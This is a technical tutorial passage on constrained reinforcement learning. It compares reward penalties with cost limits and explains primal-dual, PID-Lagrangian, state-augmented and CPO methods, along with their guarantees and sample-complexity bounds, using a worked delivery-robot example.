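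The effect of a penalty also depends on everything else in the reward. Suppose the designer cautiously sets the penalty at 7, so the robot always goes around the yard. Then customers start to pay more for quick deliveries, and the fast route's reward rises from 10 to 12. After the penalty, the fast route is worth 5, which beats 4, so the robot now crosses the yard on every trip, even though the yard is as crowded as before. Under the limit, the robot would have kept crossing on a quarter of its trips, and its best reward would have risen from 5.5 to 6. The designer would not have needed to know that the correct penalty had risen from 6 to 8.

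### The monitoring problem

One might suspect that the robot is a special case because it has a single state. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a slightly richer example. An agent patrols three regions. From $R_0$ it must move on to $R_1$ or $R_2$. From $R_1$ it can stay or return to $R_0$, and from $R_2$ it has the same choice. It must spend at least a third of its time in $R_1$ and at least a third in $R_2$, and apart from that as much time as possible in $R_0$. (As a CMDP, each step outside $R_1$ has a cost of 1 with a limit of two thirds, and a second cost does the same for $R_2$.)

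The requirements use up two thirds of the time, so at most a third is left for $R_0$. An agent that chooses between its two possible moves with equal probability at every step spends a third of its time in each region in the long run, so this policy is optimal.

To replace the requirements with weights, let each step in $R_0$ earn 1, each step in $R_1$ earn $\lambda_1$ and each step in $R_2$ earn $\lambda_2$. The best long-run behaviour then depends on the weights as follows.

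| Weights | Best behaviour | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to $R_0$ at every chance | Only half the time is left for $R_1$ and $R_2$ |
| One above 1 and above the other | Stay in that region for good | No time in the other two |
| Equal and above 1 | Stay in either $R_1$ or $R_2$ for good | No time in $R_0$ |
| One equal to 1, the other lower | Avoid the region with the lower weight | No time in that region |
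| Both equal to 1 | Anything | Every policy ties |

The coin-tossing policy is optimal only in the last row, where every other policy is optimal too, so finding the right policy is still the original problem.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be widespread because an unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a CMDP often has only randomised ones. In those CMDPs, even the correct penalty weights give the randomised policy that the designer wants the same score as some deterministic policy that either breaks a limit or earns less reward than the limits allow. Algorithms that adjust multipliers get around this by changing the weights while the agent runs, so that it can still reach the right averages.

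### What a single reward function can express

The reward hypothesis, put forward by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, underlies the use of penalties. It is the claim that maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out the conditions a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or rejecting it. Goals with limits on expected cost are good candidates for exceptions.

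Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which tasks a designer can convey with a Markov reward function, one that depends on the current step and not on the history. They consider three meanings of "task": a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each meaning, they prove that some tasks can't be conveyed by any Markov reward function. In one example with two states and two actions, the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Two deterministic policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two policies that use the same action everywhere are also optimal, even though they violate the task. For a similar reason, a Markov reward function can't convey "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

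Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward function. A linear program can find a suitable reward function, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. Their analysis covers deterministic policies in finite environments. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which resembles the robot's trouble with the price rise.

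Limits can do better on the two-state example. Suppose the agent spends half its time in each state, and one limit per action caps that action at half of all steps. The two policies that take the same action in both states each break a limit, while the two acceptable policies meet both. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves more generally that for every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies, there is a reward with several components that characterises it. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because an agent that chooses its action by coin toss in both states also meets both limits, even though it isn't one of the acceptable policies.

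Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a task as a complete ranking of all policies. They show that if any single reward function reproduces a ranking built from several rewards, a weighted sum of those rewards does too. One ranking they examine matches a cost limit. It orders policies that fall short of a threshold on one quantity by that quantity, and orders policies that meet the threshold by reward. No single reward reproduces this ranking except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already meets the threshold.

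A defender of penalties could object that a complete ranking is too much to ask, since only the best policy matters. Skalse and Abate concede that if the best policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, some reward always makes it optimal. They reply that training in a complex environment seldom finds the exact optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. The objection fails anyway when the best policy for a CMDP is randomised, as it often is, because no Markov reward can make a randomised policy the only optimal one. Under any reward that makes it optimal, always taking one of the actions it mixes does equally well. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion for all goals that are convex functions of the shares of time, a larger family that includes CMDPs.

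All these theorems assume that the reward does not depend on history. A designer could give the robot a trip counter and waive a heavy penalty on every fourth trip, and the robot would then cross on exactly a quarter of its trips. But the designer would first have to solve the constrained problem to know that a quarter is the right fraction.

### Finding a penalty that works

The practical argument for limits is that people know what level of safety they require but not what penalty would produce it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) made this argument in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. The paper also introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate reward and cost signals. The paper's main point is that no procedure turns a desired level of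 safety into a penalty that the designer can check before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

Ray and colleagues add that safety engineers already think in constraints, because making a system safe mostly means keeping it away from hazards. Safety requirements also tend to have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. A limit can be set at that point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding further reductions. Ray and colleagues also expect "don'ts" to carry over between tasks better than "dos". For example, a rule against hitting people applies to a robot whatever it is assembling, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next.

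Ray and colleagues acknowledge that this last claim is a conjecture. They also object that a fixed penalty provides for safety only in the final policy, not during training. This is true, but it favors CMDPs less than it might seem to, because a CMDP does not ensure safety during training either. It defines which policies are acceptable, and they note that staying within the limit while learning takes further methods.

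*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) shows how hard it is to find a suitable penalty by trial and error. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. The researchers tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale, and trained one agent for every combination.

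| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did the task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did the task well |

Even with a coarse grid of seven values per weight, each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search would reduce the work. With limits, the designer specifies 90% and 99% directly, and the algorithm searches for the weights.

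Critics of constrained reinforcement learning also object that it only moves the difficulty to the cost function. Someone still has to write that function, and if it leaves out a type of harm, the agent can cause that harm while staying within the limit. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't make a limit better than a penalty in this respect, because both use the same cost function.

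### When a penalty is enough

Penalties have advantages. Training is simpler because any standard algorithm can maximise $r-wc$, with no multiplier to adjust. In a finite MDP the penalised problem always has a solution, while a designer can set a limit that no policy meets. Roy and colleagues deliberately set such a limit by never allowing an agent to touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing, the policy updates became larger, and performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers to keep them bounded prevented the collapse.

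Limits can also interfere with each other. The same agents handled each of five requirements separately, but when all five applied at once, they learned behaviour that met every requirement and never accomplished the task. Roy and colleagues got them to make progress again by adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. Limits therefore remove the search over weights, but a designer may still have to help the agents learn the task.

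A penalised optimum is also never a foolish policy. Suppose $\pi$ maximises $J_r-wJ_c$ for some $w\ge 0$ and has cost $k$. For any other policy $\pi'$,

$$J_r(\pi')\le J_r(\pi)+w\big(J_c(\pi')-k\big).$$

If $\pi'$ costs no more than $k$, it earns no more reward than $\pi$. A penalised optimum is therefore the best policy for a limit equal to its own cost. The only difficulty is that the designer does not choose that cost. If $k$ is below the intended limit $d$, then by the inequality the designer forgoes at most $w(d-k)$ in reward. For the robot with a penalty of 7, this bound is $7\times0.25=1.75$, and the actual loss is 1.5.

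If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal penalty, it must be the policy that the designer wants, because Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the constrained optimum is always among the maximisers. A total ban is one such case. If the robot's limit were 0, every penalty above 6 would correctly give "always slow", so the designer could set the penalty well above 6 to allow for changes in reward, though a very large penalty can make learning harder in practice.

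A penalty can also work well when actions are continuous. Suppose a robot chooses a speed $v$ between 0 and 1, with reward $2v-v^2$ and cost $v$. Its best speed at penalty $w$ is $1-w/2$, so a penalty of 1.5 gives a speed of exactly 0.25. A slightly wrong penalty of 1.4 gives 0.3, which exceeds a limit of 0.25 by much less than the two-route robot's jump from 0 to 1. Mixing different speeds would not help this robot because the reward curve bends downwards. The right penalty still depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward doubled, a penalty of 1.5 would let the speed rise to 0.625.

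A penalty describes some costs better than a limit does. If fuel has a market price, the designer can subtract that price from the reward and let the agent buy as much as is worth buying. An arbitrary fuel limit would let the agent burn fuel for almost no benefit while it stayed under the limit, and would forbid it to burn slightly more even for a large benefit. A limit makes more sense when the requirement is itself a level, such as a contract's bound on delay, or when nobody can justify a particular penalty weight.

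### Turning a requirement into a number

A limit is easier to choose than a penalty only if its units mean something, and the units of an arbitrary cost function may not. Roy and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers had to train an unconstrained agent to see what costs were typical before picking limits in that range. They recommend indicator costs instead, which equal 1 when a specified event occurs and 0 otherwise, so that the limit is the share of steps on which the event may occur.

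A designer can require good behaviour by assigning a cost to each step where it is absent. For example, "Look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes a cost of 1 for each step the agent looks elsewhere, with a limit of 0.1. Roy and colleagues point out that this avoids a problem in reward design. An agent that gets a bonus at every step for good behaviour may prolong the episode to collect more bonuses, while an agent that is penalised at every step for bad behaviour may try to end the episode early.

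When there are several hazards, the designer has to decide whether they share a limit. In their Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues used a single cost, equal to 1 at any step where the robot did something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone or hitting a fragile vase. A single limit is easier to train with, but it lets the agent use the whole allowance on whichever hazard brings the most reward. If the limit allows 2% of steps to be unsafe, all of those steps could be collisions with people. Separate limits prevent this, but they add multipliers to adjust and make it more likely that no policy satisfies every limit.

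The last step is to match the limit to the way the algorithm adds up cost. Consider a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps. Dividing by the length gives a limit of 0.025 per step. For a discounted sum, the designer multiplies this by the sum of the weights,

$$Z=\sum_{t=0}^{999}\gamma^t=\frac{1-\gamma^{1000}}{1-\gamma},$$

which is almost exactly 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. The limit on the discounted sum is therefore 2.5, and with the normalising factor $(1-\gamma)$ in front it is 0.025 again.

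These figures describe the same requirement only if costs are spread evenly over the episode. If the agent incurs all 25 at the start, their discounted sum is about 22, almost nine times the converted limit. An agent that is unsafe only during the last 500 steps, but at each of them, has a discounted sum of about 0.65, so it meets the converted limit with twenty times the permitted number of unsafe steps. Roy and colleagues avoid the problem by checking the limit against an undiscounted average over the steps in each batch of data.

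A limit on cost per episode allows a higher cost per step when episodes are shorter. Ray and colleagues express the condition that an average training episode meets the limit $d$ as $\rho\,T\le d$, where $\rho$ is the cost per step over the whole of training and $T$ is the average episode length. With $d=25$, episodes of 1,000 steps allow a rate of 0.025, but episodes of 100 steps allow 0.25. A limit per step is the safer choice if people face the hazard at every moment, while a limit per episode is safer if what matters is damage per delivery.

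### What a stricter limit costs

A designer who sets a limit still has to weigh safety against reward, but can do so after stating the requirement. The optimal multiplier then gives the rate at which tightening the limit lowers the best reward. For the two-route robot this rate is 6 per crossing, so tightening the limit from 0.25 to 0.20 lowers the best reward by 0.30 per step. The designer has a reason to tighten the limit if they think avoiding a crossing is worth more than 6 units of reward, and to relax it if they think it is worth less.

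The multiplier does not depend on the horizon as long as reward and cost use the same one. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode and the multiplier is 6, reducing the limit to 20 lowers the best reward by at least 30 per episode. The loss can be larger because the best reward is a concave function of the limit, so each further reduction of the same size loses at least as much reward as the one before. For the robot that chooses its speed, the multiplier at a limit of 0.25 is 1.5, which gives an estimated loss of 0.15 for tightening the limit by 0.1. The actual loss is 0.16, and loosening the limit by 0.1 gains 0.14.

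At some limits, the best achievable reward changes at a different rate when the limit is tightened than when it is loosened. If the two-route robot's limit is exactly 1, tightening it lowers that reward by 6 per unit, but loosening it gains nothing. Every multiplier from 0 to 6 is optimal at that limit, and an algorithm might report any of them.

With several limits, each has its own multiplier. A multiplier of 0 means that a small change in that limit would not affect the reward. The largest multiplier belongs to the limit where a slight loosening would raise the reward most per unit of cost. Multipliers can only be meaningfully compared if their costs have comparable units, which is another argument for indicator costs.

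A designer has to interpret multipliers from a running algorithm more cautiously than those from a solved linear program. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and found higher average multipliers for the requirements that were harder to satisfy. But this agent had no other reward to earn, so stricter requirements could not reduce its reward, and the optimal multipliers were zero as long as some policy exceeded all four requirements. The averages measured how far the agent tended to fall behind in each region. They help identify the requirement that is hardest to satisfy, but they don't measure the reward lost by tightening a requirement by one unit.

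## How does an agent learn to respect a cost limit in an unknown environment?

The linear program requires every transition probability as input, but a learning agent usually has only a record of what happened when it acted. From that record it can estimate how much reward and cost its current policy incurs and which actions it should take more often. Most algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning use these estimates to search for a good policy and the right multiplier at the same time. Because the agent has to act while it searches, some of the policies it tries may exceed the limit.

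### The primal-dual method

A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy at the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier to the observed violation. To improve the policy, it needs to know how much better or worse an action is than what the policy usually does. Let $Q_r(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards, and let $V_r(s)$ be the same total if it follows its policy from the start. The difference $A_r(s,a)=Q_r(s,a)-V_r(s)$ is the reward advantage of the action. The cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ has the same definition with cost in place of reward. With one limit, each round of training has four steps:

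1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate $J_c$, $A_r$ and $A_c$ from the record.
3. Change the policy so that actions with a high value of $A_r-\lambda A_c$ become more likely.
4. Set $\lambda$ to $\max(0,\ \lambda+\eta(J_c-d))$, where $\eta>0$ is a step size.

If the delivery robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its average reward is $4+6p$ and its average cost is $p$. The fast route has a reward advantage of $6(1-p)$ and a cost advantage of $1-p$, so $A_r-\lambda A_c=(6-\lambda)(1-p)$. Step 3 makes the fast route more likely when this is positive, which requires $\lambda$ to be below 6, and less likely when $\lambda$ is above 6.

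Suppose that $\eta=1$, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and step 3 always finds the best policy for the current multiplier and chooses "always fast" in a tie.

| Round | $\lambda$ before | Policy | $J_c$ | $\lambda$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always fast | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.75 to 5.25 | always fast | 1 | 1.5 to 6 |
| 9 | 6 | always fast | 1 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 6.75 | always slow | 0 | 6.5 |
| 11 | 6.5 | always slow | 0 | 6.25 |
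| 12 | 6.25 | always slow | 0 | 6 |

Round 13 is the same as round 9, and the cycle of one fast round and three slow ones repeats forever. Over a cycle, the average cost is 0.25 and the average reward is 5.5, as in the linear program's solution. But the robot never uses the optimal policy, which takes the fast route with probability 0.25 on each trip.

The cycle occurs because the dual bound $g(\lambda)$ is V-shaped, with its minimum at $\lambda=6$. Step 4 is gradient descent on this bound, and fixed-size steps keep overshooting the minimum. If the step size $\eta$ shrinks over time, the multiplier converges to 6, but the policy still switches between the two routes.

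The multiplier also reflects past violations. As long as it never hits zero, it equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the sum of $J_c-d$ over all rounds so far. After 100 rounds the robot's multiplier is 6, so the costs exceed the limit by a total of 6, or 0.06 per round, which makes the average cost 0.31. After 1,000 rounds, with the multiplier still at 6, the average is 0.256. With $\eta=0.1$ the multiplier would need 80 rounds instead of 8 to reach 6, and the robot would cross the yard on every trip until then. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that convergence proofs for primal-dual methods have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, which may mean many rounds of violation before the penalty takes full effect.

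Starting with a high multiplier makes the agent cautious at first. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried a starting value of 1,000 on simple simulated tasks in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. The agents stayed within the limit but could earn much less reward. A high starting value also stops helping once the multiplier has come down. In another task, a simulated four-legged robot roughly met its limit until about round 350, when it learned to run. The multiplier needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than step 4 could increase the actual multiplier, and the robot's cost rose sharply.

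### Choosing a policy to deploy

If the delivery robot's training stops after a random round and the current policy is deployed, there is a one in four chance that the policy is "always fast", which breaks the limit. Otherwise it is "always slow", which earns less reward than the limit allows. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this problem can arise whenever several policies maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. If only one policy does, the policies from successive rounds approach it, and deploying the last one is reasonable.

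Gradual policy updates do not remove the problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained an agent on the three-region monitoring task with small gradient steps, and its behaviour still switched back and forth. In one cycle, the policy changed about 8,000 trial runs after the multiplier passed the switching point, because the agent had to relearn the other behaviour. During that delay the multiplier kept growing, and the temporary violation of the requirement became larger.

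One remedy is to save the policy from every round, then draw one at random at the start of each run and follow it throughout. The expected cost of this mixture is the average of the saved policies' expected costs. Leaving out the rounds in which the multiplier was still climbing brings this average closer to the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store every policy when the policies are large neural networks, and averaging the networks' parameters does not produce the same mixture. With one limit, a mixture of two well-chosen policies can do at least as well as the full mixture, but the designer needs accurate estimates of the policies' rewards and costs to choose the two and their probabilities. A mixture's cost can also vary greatly from run to run.

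Another remedy is to change the objective slightly so that the best policy varies smoothly with the multiplier. A common way to do this is to add a bonus of $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The robot's best policy at multiplier $\lambda$ then takes the fast route with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-6)/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau=1$ and $\eta=1$, the multiplier rises steadily to about 7.1, where $p=0.25$, and stays there, so the last policy is now the right one. But the bonus has to be large enough relative to the step size. Near the solution, each round multiplies the remaining error in $\lambda$ by about $1-0.19\,\eta/\tau$. With $\eta=1$, this factor is 0.81 for $\tau=1$ but $-2.75$ for $\tau=0.05$, so the multiplier oscillates again with the smaller bonus.

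A large bonus also rewards useless randomness. If the robot could stay in its depot for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, with $\tau=1$ it would do so on about 1.3% of steps and lose about 0.05 of reward per step. A smaller $\tau$ would reduce this loss but would require a smaller $\eta$ and longer training.

### Putting the multiplier in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep the switching in the deployed agent. During training, their algorithm draws many combinations of state and multiplier and trains a single policy $\pi(a\mid s,\lambda)$ to maximize the reward $r-\lambda(c-d)$. Because the multiplier is an input to the policy, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do this training. After deployment, the agent follows the policy for a fixed number of steps, compares its average cost over those steps with the limit, and updates $\lambda$ as in step 4.

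For the delivery robot with an update after every trip and $\eta=1$, each crossing adds 0.75 to $\lambda$ and each trip around the yard subtracts 0.25. Once $\lambda$ reaches 6, the robot crosses on every fourth trip. A deterministic robot needs this schedule to do better than "always slow", and $\lambda$ serves as the counter. Starting at $\lambda=6$ rather than 0 spares the people in the yard the eight crossings it would take to raise $\lambda$ to 6.

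Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that with this method, the long-run average cost of each run meets the limit with probability 1. This is a stronger guarantee than a CMDP requires, because a CMDP limits only the average over runs. They also prove that with one limit, the expected long-run reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ is the largest possible gap between a step's cost and the limit. For the robot, this bound is 0.28, although the actual loss is zero. In their four-region test, the agent met all its requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

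The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with a margin, that rewards and costs are bounded, and that the average cost between two updates is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost. The agent must also have learned the best policy for every multiplier, which requires more learning than a single policy does. After deployment, it must still measure costs correctly. If the robot's crossing detector always reported 0, the multiplier would fall below 6 and the robot would cross on every trip.

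### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as a controller, a device that adjusts an input to hold a measurement at a set value, like a thermostat. Step 4 adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. If the system responds slowly, an integral controller overshoots. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit and then pushes the cost far below it.

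The delivery robot shows this when its policy changes gradually. Suppose the probability $p$ of taking the fast route changes at the rate $6-\lambda$, and the multiplier changes at the rate $\alpha(p-0.25)$. Differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot p=-\alpha\,(p-0.25),$$

the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. As long as $p$ stays between 0 and 1, it swings around 0.25 forever. If the rate of change of $\lambda$ has an extra term $\beta\dot p$, the equation becomes $\ddot p=-\alpha(p-0.25)-\beta\dot p$. The new term acts as friction, so $p$ settles at 0.25 and $\lambda$ at 6.

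The extra term amounts to adding a multiple of the current violation to $\lambda$, which is proportional control. Stooke and colleagues combine it with integral control and a derivative term that reacts to rising cost. After round $k$, their PID rule sets

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\max(0,\ J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_{k-1}))\big),$$

where $\Delta_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ is the current violation and $I_k=\max(0,\ I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)$ is the running total. The proportional term responds at once to a violation and shrinks as soon as the violation does. The derivative term raises the multiplier when cost is increasing, even if it is still below the limit, and ignores decreases. The integral term is still necessary, because the other two are zero when the cost sits exactly at the limit, while the robot's multiplier must stay at 6 there. With $K_P=K_D=0$, the rule is the plain update.

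Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot under the plain update in most of the Safety Gym tasks. A larger $K_I$ reduced it, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the agents earned less reward. Adding the proportional term damped the swings at moderate values of $K_I$ without lowering the reward. They also divide the objective by $1+\lambda$, so that a large multiplier does not cause a huge policy update. The settings still depend on the scale of the reward, because the optimal $\lambda$ does, so they rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient.

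The benefit of PID control may depend on the task and the underlying algorithm. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and plain multiplier updates on its tasks, even after considerable tuning. PID control also can't stop the cycle in the table above, because every round ends with "always fast" or "always slow" whatever the multiplier is, so no multiplier rule can make the policy settle in between.

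### Constrained Policy Optimization

In a primal-dual method, the multiplier reacts to violations that have already happened. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to predict the cost of a new policy before the agent uses it. The derivation starts from an exact formula for the difference in cost between the current policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$. The cost advantage of an action under $\pi$ is

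$$A_c^{\pi}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_c^{\pi}(s')\big]-V_c^{\pi}(s).$$

Consider a run of the new policy, and add up $\gamma^t A_c^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$ over all its steps. On average the $V$ terms of neighbouring steps cancel, which leaves the discounted cost of the run minus $V_c^{\pi}(s_0)$. Taking the expectation and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives

$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim x_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

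where $x_{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi'$ spends in state $s$. The agent can't evaluate the right-hand side in advance, because it has no data on how often the new policy would visit each state. CPO therefore uses the shares $x_\pi$ of the current policy, which the agent can sample.

This substitution is accurate if the two policies are similar. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Let $\bar D$ be the average of this distance between the action choices of $\pi$ and $\pi'$, over the states that $\pi$ visits. A different action can change the agent's path for the rest of the run, which lasts about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps after discounting. The sum of $|x_{\pi'}(s) - x_\pi(s)|$ over all states is therefore at most $2\gamma\bar D/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest absolute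 value, over all states, of the expected cost advantage of the new policy's action. The error in the predicted cost is then at most $2\gamma\epsilon\bar D/(1-\gamma)$.

In practice it is easier to limit the KL divergence, a measure of how easily samples from one distribution can be told apart from samples of another. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. CPO finds the next policy by solving

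$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim x_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & J_c(\pi_k)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim x_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\\
& \text{average KL divergence of } \pi \text{ from } \pi_k\le\delta.
\end{aligned}$$

The last condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the prediction to be usable. The average KL divergence is at most $\delta$, so $\bar D\le\sqrt{\delta/2}$ and

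$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Achiam and colleagues leave out the normalising factor in $J_c$, so their version has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the fast route on 20% of trips, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$. The next update raises this share to 25%, where the predicted cost equals the limit, and later updates leave it there. CPO therefore finds the randomised optimum without cycling. But the bound only guarantees a cost of at most 0.95 after this update, because $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and is multiplied by about 14. The true cost is 0.25, since the prediction is exact when there is only one state. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the bound to limits that also account for the variability of cost, and notes that the bound still loosens as the discount factor approaches 1 unless the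 trust region also shrinks.

Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would meet the limit every time. It adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost, but when the discount factor is near 1, the resulting steps are too small to be useful. CPO risks a small violation so that the agent can learn faster.

The implementation also replaces reward and cost with linear functions of the network's parameters, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. The dual of this simplified problem has one unknown per cost limit plus one for the trust region, and CPO solves it from scratch at every update instead of carrying a multiplier over. It then shrinks the update until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, CPO makes an update aimed only at reducing cost. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues add the estimated probability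 of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost of each time step. The violation bound assumes exact advantages and costs, so it does not cover errors in estimating them from a limited number of runs.

### What a guarantee can cover

A theorem that an algorithm "satisfies the constraints" can mean very different things for the people near the agent while it trains.

| Guarantee | What must hold | Typical assumptions |
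|---|---|---|
| Feasible final policy | The policy that training returns meets the limit | Some policy meets the limit with a margin |
| Bounded total violation | The violations over $K$ episodes add up to much less than $K$ | Some policy meets the limit; finitely many states and actions |
| No violation during learning | Every policy the agent uses meets the limit | A known safe starting policy and a rough model with a known error bound |

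All three concern expected cost, so a single run may exceed the limit even under the last guarantee.

Bounds on total violation depend heavily on how the violations are added up. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish a signed total, in which episodes below the limit offset those above it, from a total that counts only the episodes above. Under the delivery robot's cycle, the signed total after 1,000 rounds is 6. The second total is 192, because the robot exceeded the limit by 0.75 in 256 rounds, and this total keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. If each violation can injure someone, only the second total is relevant, because staying below the limit in one round doesn't undo an injury in another.

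Efroni and colleagues prove that for two algorithms based on linear programming, the total violation without cancellation grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes halve the average violation. One of these algorithms considers every CMDP consistent with the data so far and plays the best policy for the most favourable one. The agent therefore tries routes that might have a low cost, and accepts violations while it finds out. For two primal-dual algorithms, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed total, and they left open whether a stronger result was possible. The entropy bonus shows how to get a stronger result in the robot's case. With $\tau=1$ and $\eta=1$, the cost approaches the limit from above without crossing it, and the violations over all of training add up to only 7.1.

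### How many samples a good final policy takes

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) considers a learner with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it chooses. The learner must find a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best constrained reward. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may exceed the cost limit by up to $\varepsilon$, while under strict feasibility it may not exceed the limit at all. The algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often, builds an estimated CMDP from the results, and runs a primal-dual method inside it. It returns the mixture of the policies from all rounds. The learner tries these policies only in the estimated model, so any violations during learning do not occur in the real environment.

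The number of samples depends on $\zeta$, the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, Vaswani and colleagues' results in the normalised units used here are, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

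In the paper's own units, which omit the normalising factor, the denominator contains $(1-\gamma)^3$ for the relaxed problem and $(1-\gamma)^5$ for the strict one. The relaxed bound is the same as for an MDP without constraints. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for the strict problem, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

The extra factor $1/\zeta^2$ arises because the learner must estimate costs more precisely to be sure of meeting the limit $d$. It aims for a tighter limit $d-\kappa$, with $\kappa$ large enough to cover its estimation error. This lowers the best reward by about $\lambda^*\kappa$, where the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ can be as large as $1/\zeta$. To lose at most $\varepsilon$ in reward, the learner needs $\kappa\approx\varepsilon\zeta$, so it must estimate costs to within $\varepsilon\zeta$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Sampling error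 falls with the square root of the number of samples, so this takes $1/\zeta^2$ times as many. A robot with a limit of 0.25 and a zero-cost route has $\zeta=0.25$ and needs about 16 times as many samples for strict feasibility. With a limit of 0.05, it needs about 400 times as many.

With 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the relaxed formula gives 16 million samples, and the strict one gives 256 million for $\zeta=0.25$. These figures leave out constant factors. The sample counts also grow with the number of states, so the formulas are of little use for neural networks with continuous inputs.

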